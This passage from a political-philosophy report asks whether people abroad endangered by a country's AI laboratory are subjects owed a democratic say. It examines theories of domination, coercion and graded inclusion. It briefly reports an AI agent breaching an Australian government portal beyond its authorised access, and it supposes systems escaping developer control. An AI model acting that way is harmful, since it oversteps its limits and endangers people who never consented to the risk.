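Suppose another laboratory builds the same system and threatens to switch it on unless B pays a ransom. That laboratory coerces the people of B, while the first, which switches its system on without telling them, does not. This is a little strange, because the first laboratory may put them in greater danger, since the blackmailer has a reason to wait for the money. Abizadeh could fairly say that a careless developer commits a different wrong from a blackmailer. But then coercion can't be the only kind of power that matters to people who live with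 the risk.

### Is imposing a risk a form of interference?

On Pettit's account, the laboratory dominates the nurse if it can interfere with her choices more or less at its own discretion. He counts replacing an option with a worse one as interference. The nurse plans to spend the next ten years raising her daughter in Nairobi. Once the laboratory starts its system, she can still do so, but with an added chance that a disaster will kill them both. If the disaster could strike anywhere, her options to live elsewhere get worse in the same way.

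Philosophers of risk have defended this idea. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that putting someone at risk takes safe options away from her and so reduces her autonomy, even if she is never harmed. Maria Paola Ferretti argues in "Risk Imposition and Freedom" (2016) that imposing a risk on a person reduces her overall freedom.

The obvious objection is that if the disaster never happens, the nurse's options turn out to have been just as good as before. In that case she will have done everything she planned, and she may never have heard of the laboratory.

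But an option can get worse even when nothing goes wrong. If a man saws halfway through one plank of a footbridge, walkers who miss that plank still get across, but he has made the bridge unsafe for all of them, including those who never find out. Someone who counted only falls would have to wait for an accident before saying whether he had done anything to the walkers.

A more serious difficulty is that almost everybody imposes risks. A driver makes the street slightly more dangerous for every pedestrian on it. If imposing such a risk is interference, it might seem that all drivers dominate all pedestrians.

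Drivers don't dominate the pedestrians they put at risk, because domination requires more than interference. A driver must keep to a speed limit and can lose her licence, and pedestrians can usually vote on these rules. Many pedestrians also drive, so they impose much the same risk on her at other times. The laboratory's risk is different because the nurse does nothing that puts its staff in comparable danger and has no share in making whatever rules apply to it. It therefore seems reasonable to accept that risk is a kind of interference and rely on the other conditions of domination to limit the number of subjects.

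### Accidents that nobody wills

No developer wants to kill the nurse. If a system escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster, the developer hasn't chosen that disaster. This looks like a problem for Pettit's account, because a dominator is supposed to be able to interfere at will.

The laboratory can, however, choose whether to take the risk. Suppose a man practises with a rifle by firing over a wall into a crowded market, hoping to miss everyone. Although he can't control whether a bullet hits anybody, he can choose not to fire, and that is enough to put the people in the market in his power. The laboratory has the same kind of control if it can foresee the danger and decide whether to go ahead.

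Whether developers hold power over the people they put at risk depends partly on whether they can foresee the risk. Suppose a chemist invents a useful paint that turns out to be poisonous, for reasons nobody could have known. He has harmed his customers, but it would be odd to say that he had them in his power all along, because he didn't know there was anything to use or hold back. AI companies can't generally claim the same ignorance. Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged after the signing of the accord that AI carries "very real risks".

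The Medicare case falls between the chemist and the man with the rifle. OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and decided how closely to watch it, but it didn't choose the portal and didn't notice the breach for almost two months. Its discretion was over how much care to take, like that of the dam owner who neglects his wall.

The laboratory has this kind of power only while it can still hold back or shut down its system. If the system later acts beyond anyone's control, the laboratory has no more power over the nurse than she has over it, and she can't usefully demand a say from anyone. So on this account she has to claim a say before the dangerous decision, whereas compensation for most accidents can wait until after they happen.

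Domination could also arise from a company's ability to attack deliberately. A company whose agent can break into a government portal by accident could presumably tell an agent to do it on purpose. If it could do this without much difficulty or danger to itself, it would dominate people abroad in the most ordinary sense. At present, a company would probably face serious consequences for deliberately attacking an allied government, so its power is limited. That power would grow if AI systems became better at such attacks or at hiding who was behind them.

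### The developer or the state that could stop it

If the laboratory can create the risk and A's government can forbid it, either might be the one with power over the nurse. Suppose the dam has a government inspector who can order the owner to keep the gates shut. The villagers are safer, since a flood now requires the owner to want it and the inspector to allow it. But if the inspector may decide as he likes, the villagers still have no control, and they depend on his goodwill as well as the owner's.

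A government that knows about a risk, can end it with one order and decides not to act has made a decision about that risk. For the same reason, control over a dangerous activity was enough for the Inter-American Court. The objection that a government doesn't interfere with anybody by leaving a company alone has some force if the government knows nothing about the company or is too weak to act. But the American government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly when it wanted to.

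Competition between developers makes the state more important. When OpenAI shelved its model, its rivals remained free to release theirs. If six companies each build dangerous systems, none of them controls the total risk to the nurse, just as no single house buyer controlled segregation in Detroit. Each company still controls the risk it adds. Each buyer contributed very little to segregation, but a single AI system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the companies can't avoid responsibility by pointing to one another. A's government can restrict all the companies on its territory, so it has more power over the total risk than any one of them does, though it has little power over developers in other countries.

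What counts as controlling these power-holders also matters. Lovett requires only effective rules that are common knowledge among those concerned. The White House accord does little to meet this standard because companies can abandon their promises, and an unpublished testing framework does little because people abroad don't know what it requires. A published law with real penalties would do much more. Pettit would still ask what control the nurse had over the law, since A's parliament could repeal it without consulting her.

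Her own government might offer some protection. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argued that states are less free to act abroad because other governments can object, and Australia's response is a useful test of this. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman admitted that the company had "problems" with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator and mandatory reporting of incidents. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

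This substantial response may make developers more careful. But the agent reportedly broke no existing Australian law, and HeadTopics doesn't expect OpenAI to face consequences for the hack. The government doesn't plan to introduce its legislation until 2027. Australia is also a rich country with close ties to Washington, so poorer states could expect less. And penalties deter catastrophes less well than ordinary carelessness, because no court could collect an adequate fine for a catastrophe, and the courts might not survive one.

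### Inferiors who never meet their superiors

On Kolodny's version of the power reading, the nurse is a subject only if strangers can rank above or below one another. A servant meets his master every day and has to adjust his behaviour to him. The nurse doesn't have to defer to anybody in A and may not feel inferior to anyone in her daily life, so it is doubtful that this version includes her.

Relations between governments and developers come closer to being relations of power. According to HeadTopics, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman earlier in September, about a week before OpenAI formally told the government about the breach. Altman may not have known about it, but his company's security team did. It is rather humbling for a politician to have to ask a foreign company what it has done in his own country's systems, and Australians might reasonably feel humbled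 too, since Marles was there on their behalf.

Someone convinced by this could say that the nurse ranks below A's citizens because her country ranks below theirs. But that considerably extends a theory about relations between persons. It also seems to misidentify her complaint, because she would presumably object to the laboratory even if B were the more powerful country.

### Power over people's capacity to run their lives

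On Macdonald's version, the power must have an identifiable holder and must seriously affect people's capacity to lead autonomous lives. The first condition is easy to meet, since the laboratory and A's government are both identifiable. A system that could kill the nurse meets the second, because it threatens her capacity to do anything at all. The Medicare breach is not nearly serious enough to meet the second condition if the agent never reached anyone's personal records.

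The condition doesn't specify how likely the serious effect has to be. Certain death is obviously serious, but people accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death whenever they leave the house. Macdonald's test needs a threshold somewhere between the two, and there doesn't seem to be a natural place to draw it.

Fraser's theory also requires ground rules for how people interact, so it might apply better to the accord than to any single laboratory. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If those standards became the working rules for AI development everywhere, the companies would begin to resemble a governance structure in Fraser's sense. So far, they have mostly made promises about their own conduct.

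### An illustration with numbers

Invented figures make it easier to see how far the power reading reaches. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and everyone is equally likely to be among the victims. This is not an estimate of any real system's danger. Each person's risk of dying in the disaster is then

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

Suppose also that A has 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, roughly the share of the United States. About 4% of the people at risk are then subjects if being a subject depends on living in A, while all of them are if it depends on exposure to the risk.

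| Chance of the disaster | Each person's risk | Expected deaths in A | Expected deaths elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 786,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 34 | 786 |

The expected number of deaths is an average over many imaginary repetitions, in each of which this cause kills either nobody or 820 million people.

Given these figures, it may matter who decides. A's voters might accept the gamble because they expect the system to cure diseases and make them richer. If they count only deaths in A, they weigh these benefits against about 4% of the expected loss. They could get the decision wrong without being especially selfish, since electorates usually think mainly about their own country.

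As Fung and Gray note, some versions of the all-affected principle give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Under these versions, people outside A would have about 96% of the influence over the laboratory if only the risk counted. The power reading implies only that they are subjects. It leaves open whether each should have an equal say or whether a different arrangement would give them enough control.

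The principle makes everyone on earth a subject here because, in this example, one decision endangers everyone. If a factory's fumes reached three towns, the same reasoning would include only the people in those towns. This answers a critic who might object that a principle that includes everyone fails to single anyone out, a worry similar to the one the European judges had about climate change.

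### If the chance is one in a million

If the chance is 1 in a million, the same people are at risk and A still has about 4% of them. The change in probability affects only how much the laboratory does to each of them, which matters more on some versions of the power reading than on others.

The size of the risk matters a great deal for anyone who measures freedom by probability, as Carter and Kramer do. At the higher chance of disaster, the nurse loses about 1 part in 10,000 of each option she had. At the lower chance, 1 in 10 million, she loses a thousandth as much. On Macdonald's version, too, that lower risk is probably too small to affect the nurse's capacity to run her life. If it were enough, an airline would need the consent of everybody under its flight paths.

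On Pettit's version, the present level of risk matters less than who can change it. Suppose the laboratory runs its system with every known safeguard, so that the chance of disaster is 1 in a million. The safeguards are expensive, and the laboratory could drop them tomorrow without asking anyone, which would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000. The nurse is fairly safe today, but only because the laboratory has decided to be careful. She has much the same complaint as the villagers below a well-run dam. Her complaint would be weaker if published and enforceable rules kept the laboratory from dropping the safeguards, even if the chance of disaster were still 1 in a million.

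Small risks can also add up. If developers make a thousand independent decisions, each with a 1 in a million chance of the disaster, the overall chance is just under 1 in 1,000. If a threshold were applied to each decision separately, the nurse would never have a claim, even though she faced almost the same risk as in the first example. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to a developer's power to make such decisions over several years, or to the government's power over all of them.

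Nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, because no such disaster has happened and outsiders rely heavily on what developers tell them about their own systems. This is awkward for any version with a threshold. If the laboratory's own estimate decided whether the nurse was a subject, the laboratory could remove her claim by giving a low estimate.

### Verdicts for four people

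The table applies the readings to the decision to build the system, using the figure of 1 in 1,000. The foreign user has an account with the laboratory's chatbot, and the foreign developer sells AI software in A. Neither lives in A. The authority column repeats the earlier results about whom A's laws and the laboratory's terms claim to bind.

| Person | Authority reading | Coercion | Domination | Superior power | Public power |
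|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident of A with a vote | Subject of the law on building AI | Subject of A's penalties, though the risk itself coerces nobody | Subject of the laboratory, and less clearly of the state, which her vote helps to control | Possibly the laboratory's inferior, but the equal of other voters | Subject |
| Foreign user | Not for this decision, though the laboratory's terms may bind her | Not a subject | Subject | Doubtful, since she can close her account | Subject |
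| Foreign developer | Not for this decision, though A's rules on sales may bind him | Not for this decision, though A may be able to punish him for breaking its sales rules | Subject | Doubtful | Subject |
| Foreign non-user | Not a subject | Not a subject | Subject | Doubtful | Subject |

The entries in the domination column are based on the assumptions that risk can be interference and that no effective rules constrain the laboratory. If the risk were 1 in a million, the entries for public power would probably change to "not a subject", while those for domination would depend on whether the laboratory could raise the risk at will.

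On the versions based on domination and public power, it makes no difference whether someone abroad uses the chatbot or sells software in A, because they would still be exposed to the risk if they stopped.

The foreign developer may differ from the other people the laboratory puts at risk. If he builds a system as dangerous as the laboratory's, each can endanger the other, like the two farmers who could burn down each other's barns. Neither then has a good claim to be the other's inferior. The nurse across the street is at risk from both and cannot endanger either in return.

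## Proposals that give each reading a different job

Several theorists think it is too crude to ask only whether the nurse in state B is a subject of A's decision about the laboratory, as this report has done so far. They hold that being bound, being coerced and being exposed to harm can each give a person a different claim on those who decide. If they are right, A might owe the nurse something even if it doesn't owe her a vote.

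### Subjection as one way of being affected

Goodin and Arrhenius hold that subjection is only one way of being affected. If they are right, the nurse has a claim because the risk affects her, whether or not she is a subject.

How much of a say people get could depend on how much the decision affects them. Goodin and Arrhenius, in their working paper in the volume that Bowman edited, mention the suggestion that slightly affected people should have a right to petition and more affected people a vote. Defenders of the all-subjected principle usually hope to avoid such gradations, but Goodin and Arrhenius argue that subjection comes in degrees too. Someone who visits family in South Africa for a week or two every few years is barely subject to its laws, while someone who spends half of every year there is much more so. There is no obvious point between these two cases at which a person should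 get a vote.

They also argue that including too many people would do little harm if everyone votes according to her own interests, because those who have nothing at stake will stay at home or vote at random, and the random votes will cancel out. They admit that this is a big "if". Apartheid South Africa, which they mention, shows one problem. Only people who were not black could vote on laws that governed only black people, and those voters cared a great deal about the result. Votes on AI would raise a similar problem, since a voter in a country with its own AI companies might want to close A's laboratory simply because it is a competitor.

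Goodin, in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), asks which people should share a government. He thinks it depends on how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain their dealings are. Living close together used to be a good sign of all four, so it once made sense to define electorates by territory. The nurse's connection with the laboratory is very deep, since the laboratory may kill her, but it is narrow and far from certain. Goodin allows that one unlikely encounter, such as with a cancer specialist, can matter more than many routine ones, so her claim may still hold.

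He suggests that when few of a state's laws affect distant people, those people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide authority by subject. The nurse could then vote on A's AI licences but not on its schools. This fits her complaint well, but the subjects would be hard to separate, because A's policies on power stations and on visas for engineers also affect how quickly the laboratory can build.

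### Consideration, protection and membership

Bauböck calls three principles of inclusion "not rivals but friends", because each has its own purpose. People whose interests a decision affects can demand that the decision-makers consider those interests and justify the result. People under a state's coercive power can demand the equal protection of its laws and a way to contest them. Only people with a lasting stake in a political community can demand citizenship and the full vote that goes with it.

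He keeps the third claim narrow partly because he thinks democracy needs boundaries. People need democracy because they differ in their interests, identities and ideas, but they can practise it only within a bounded group. A principle that removed every boundary would therefore undermine democracy, which it was supposed to extend.

The nurse clearly has the first claim. The risk doesn't coerce her, so it doesn't give her the second. She also seems to lack the third, because although her life may depend on what A decides, her future isn't tied to belonging to A the way a long-term resident's is.

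This gives her less recourse than a tourist on a week's holiday, who can contest A's laws in A's courts. The odd result arises because the scheme has no separate category for people who are in someone's power without being governed. It groups them with everyone else affected by a decision, so the villagers below the dam get the same kind of claim as the grower who lost a market for her flowers.

David Owen draws a simpler distinction between a claim to have one's interests justly considered and a claim to be a member. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, cites him to support the point that participation is only one way to ensure that decision-makers consider people's interests properly. A job candidate may have more at stake than anyone on the selection committee. The committee should judge her fairly, but nobody thinks she should join it. Similarly, the employees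 of firms bidding for a government contract don't get a vote on which bid wins.

But an unsuccessful candidate, like a rejected suitor in Nozick's example, loses nothing she already had, whereas the nurse could lose her life. It is also unclear what "just consideration" gives her if only the officials who owe it to her judge whether they have provided it. She would at least need someone independent to check.

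### Two complaints and two remedies

Gray comes closest to giving each reading its own job. He matches the complaints of domination and usurpation with different remedies.

He argues that because domination comes in degrees, its remedy does too. The remedy has to make the weaker party secure, but this doesn't always require equal voting rights.

Usurpation does not seem to Gray to come in degrees. His example is a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule, serves her constituents' interests perfectly and would probably win their support if she asked for it. Nobody has a complaint about domination, but she is still deciding for people on matters that are theirs to decide, and drawing them into arrangements they had no part in shaping. Gray thinks only a full and equal say can put this right.

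The complaint behind the power reading is domination. The complaint behind the authority reading, that people's obedience is claimed while they have no part in the decision, seems close to usurpation, although Gray's own test is whether people are unwillingly made to sustain an arrangement. If these pairings are right, people subject to either power or authority have a democratic complaint, but only those subject to authority should have an equal vote.

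The nurse would then have a claim to security. A has her in its power, but it doesn't act in her name or ask her to pay for the laboratory. (Arguably, A's laws against computer intrusion enlist her a little, by requiring her to leave the laboratory alone.) A long-term resident of A who pays taxes that subsidize the laboratory but can't vote has the stronger complaint of usurpation.

This explains rather well why voting rights tend to go with membership. It is harder to accept Gray's further claim that usurpation gives people much weightier reasons for demanding rights than other complaints do. Most people would rather miss a vote on their city's budget than live below a neglected dam. He could answer that usurpation is the weightier reason for an equal vote in particular, while severe domination may call for another strong remedy. But then it is misleading to rank the vote above all other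 remedies, because a power to stop the laboratory would give the nurse more protection than any single voter in A has.

### What the decision is for

In *Who Should Decide?*, Laura Valentini doubts that any general principle can determine who should have a vote, and she rejects both readings as ways to decide this. If a stranger insists on entering her flat, she can have the police keep him out without first consulting him, so coercion doesn't always require giving people a say. Neither does claiming authority, since a teacher claims it over her pupils without having to let them help set the exam.

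Beckman could exempt the classroom, as he could the chess federation, but he would then concede part of Valentini's point, because something other than subjection would have to determine which bodies ought to be democratic. Valentini sees democracy as a family of institutions that people have good reason to adopt in some circumstances, for the sake of values such as equality, security and stability. She thinks we should ask which workable distribution of power would best serve these values.

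She tests this on two votes from 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she minded her exclusion from the Brexit referendum more than her exclusion from the American presidential election, even though she thought the election mattered more and its effects would be harder to escape. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while the United States couldn't realistically have let the whole world vote. EU residents had also moved to Britain on an understanding about their rights that the referendum might overturn, and the United States had no such understanding with her.

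The nurse is in much the same position as a non-American in 2016. She has a lot at stake and no way to opt out, but A hasn't broken any agreement with her, and a worldwide ballot on each licence wouldn't be feasible. On Valentini's view, A therefore probably doesn't wrong her by denying her a ballot. But A could feasibly publish the results of safety tests, hear objections from other governments or join a treaty. What is feasible also depends partly on A, since a state that has refused to help set up a joint institution can't use its absence as an excuse.

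Eva Erman also looks at the circumstances, but concentrates on an institution's function. In *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2020), she argues that the requirements of legitimacy vary with it. Roughly, people should have an equal say in making the rules that govern them, while a body that carries out or monitors the rules can get its mandate from the rule-makers. The nurse would have a strong claim to representation in an international body that set limits on training AI systems everywhere, and a much weaker one in a body that only inspected laboratories. But the approach is little help in assessing her claims against the laboratory itself, which governs only its staff and perhaps its users.

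### Changing what A may decide

Miller argues that theorists have focused too much on constituency, his term for who belongs to the electorate, and that domain and scope also matter. A decision's domain is where and to whom it applies, and a democratic body's scope is the range of issues it may decide. For example, Oxford City Council can organize rubbish collection in Oxford but can't run the health service, and there is no need to think this undemocratic.

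The ideal is for all three to match, so that a group of people decides matters that are properly its own, for the area where its members live. If they don't match, one can change any of them. Miller doesn't discuss AI, but his scheme suggests three ways to deal with the laboratory:

- Change the constituency by giving the people of B a vote in A.
- Change the domain by confining the effects of A's decision to A. A factory could move away from the border, but a laboratory can't do the equivalent if its system might cause a disaster anywhere. (This stretches Miller's term, since he means the people to whom decisions apply.)
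- Change the scope by taking the decision away from A. A could still license ordinary AI systems, but systems that might cause a catastrophe abroad would need the approval of a joint body, or would be forbidden altogether.

The third option seems the best of these. As in War, A's voters could outvote the people of B, and Miller warns that a majority may harden its position when newcomers challenge it. He similarly argues that states should usually stop making laws that apply to the whole world and cooperate with other states, rather than enfranchise everyone the laws cover.

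A joint body would still need members and a voting rule, so the boundary problem returns at a higher level. Miller prefers units whose members can treat one another as political equals and feel some solidarity. People across the world feel little solidarity with one another, which counts against a global parliament but perhaps not against an agency with a single task. Arms inspections, for example, don't require solidarity among the people of the inspected states.

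### What a say can consist of

Much of this disagreement comes from using "a say" to mean several different things. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence by speaking at a council meeting or the United Nations, by joining a protest, or by belonging to a union that negotiates for them. Their influence can also be passive, if the law requires decision-makers to review how a decision will affect those people.

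The table matches the main forms with the relations that might justify them. The last column applies them to the nurse.

| Form of say | What it gives a person | Relation said to justify it | The nurse's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | The same share in a decision as everyone else who votes on it | Rules that claim her obedience (Beckman), usurpation (Gray) or a lasting stake in the community (Bauböck) | Weak in A, but strong in a joint body that makes rules for her |
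| Vote on one subject | A share in decisions of that kind only | Laws of that kind systematically affect her (Goodin) | Possible for AI licences |
| Veto | The power to block a decision | Severe power over her that she can't escape | Possible, though only through her government |
| Right to contest | A hearing before an independent body that can order a change | Coercion (Bauböck), or domination | Strong if A or the laboratory dominates her |
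| Right to reasons | An explanation that shows how the decision-makers weighed her interests | The decision affects her (Bauböck) | Strong |
| Consultation | A chance to be heard before the decision | Interests that she needs to explain to the decision-makers herself (Miller) | Fairly strong, probably through representatives |

The case for a veto is that nobody can outvote its holder. If B could block the licence, the laboratory could no longer endanger B's people without their government's consent. But a veto also gives its holder power over everybody else. B could demand money for its consent, or block a system that would save millions of lives elsewhere.

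A veto becomes very restrictive if every exposed country has one. Suppose that each of the 193 members of the United Nations has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a given system, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is 0.95 to the power of 193, or about 1 in 20,000. Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the system would go ahead about one time in seven. A general veto would therefore come close to a ban, which may be right for some systems but needs its own defence.

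The right to contest looks more promising. A country couldn't stop a project merely by disliking it, since an independent body would have to find its objection justified. The right may also protect the nurse better than a vote, because a successful challenge could suspend the licence, whereas her vote would be one among billions. But A would have to accept the independent body's rulings, including those against its own companies.

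Consultation is the easiest form to provide, and governments may be tempted to offer it instead of something stronger. It is useful if the decision is still open and outsiders know something the laboratory doesn't, such as how badly their hospitals would cope with a disaster. It is much less useful once the laboratory has built the system.

### Voice without a vote in AI governance

The United Nations offers people outside the leading AI countries a limited voice. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other interested parties discuss how to cooperate.

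The Panel can inform policy but can't prescribe it, and the Dialogue has no power to license or stop a laboratory. On Erman's approach, the nurse doesn't need a vote in either, because neither makes rules for her. But neither gives her any control over the risk. The Panel may still help her by providing an independent account of the danger, since a right to contest a decision is of little use to people who depend on the laboratory's own account.

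The Dialogue is a form of consultation open to all member states, including those with no large AI companies. But the nurse takes part only through her government. If B is a dictatorship, its delegate might say nothing she would want said. If B is a democracy, the delegate can put her objections to A, but A doesn't have to answer them.

Parliaments can demand answers more directly. In October 2026, after the Medicare incident, OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times reported that the company was contrite but avoided full public exposure (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare...*, 2026).

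This resembles a right to reasons. Elected representatives of people abroad questioned the company, and it had to give some account of itself. But the questions came after the event, and a hearing is less useful to the public when fewer of the answers are given in public. Australia's parliament also can't withdraw permissions that the American government has given OpenAI. It has some leverage because it can regulate the company's business in Australia. It would have much less over a laboratory that sold nothing there, though that laboratory might be just as dangerous to Australians.

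### Does graded inclusion give up political equality?

All these proposals give some people more of a say than others. A critic might object that this abandons the central democratic idea that everyone counts equally. Property qualifications for voting also rested on the claim that some people had more at stake, and colonial governments could consult their subjects without giving them power. If powerful states decide who gets a vote and who is only consulted, the nurse will probably only be consulted.

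Fung and Gray defend proportional influence by arguing that treating people as free equals needn't mean giving everyone the same influence over everything. A school's parent-teacher association admits parents and teachers but usually not the neighbours, and nobody thinks this makes the neighbours second-class citizens. Gray similarly argues that people can be included to different degrees without having unequal standing, as long as each gets the consideration her circumstances call for. If an Australian laboratory endangered Americans, they would have the same claim against Australia that Australians would have against the United States if the roles were reversed.

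This answer works well for people with different amounts at stake, but less well for the nurse and a voter in A if they run the same risk of dying in the same disaster. The voter can help remove the government that licensed the laboratory, while the nurse may only be able to write to it, and their stakes can't explain that difference.

A defender of graded inclusion has to say that the voter has extra rights because he also lives under A's licensing law, pays its taxes and will live with whatever else its parliament decides. These are reasons to give him, and not the nurse, a vote in A. But they aren't reasons to protect him better from the disaster, because being subject to A's tax law doesn't make his life more valuable than hers.

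So the two of them can have different kinds of say, as long as hers protects her from the risk about as well as his protects him. Neither a single vote nor a single letter is likely to change anything, so the fair comparison is between what each group can do together. The voters of A can replace a government that takes too many risks, and no number of letters gives the people of B a comparable power. Consulting the people of B is therefore not enough to treat them as equals. Giving them an independent body that could suspend the licence at their request might be enough, even if none of them ever voted in A.
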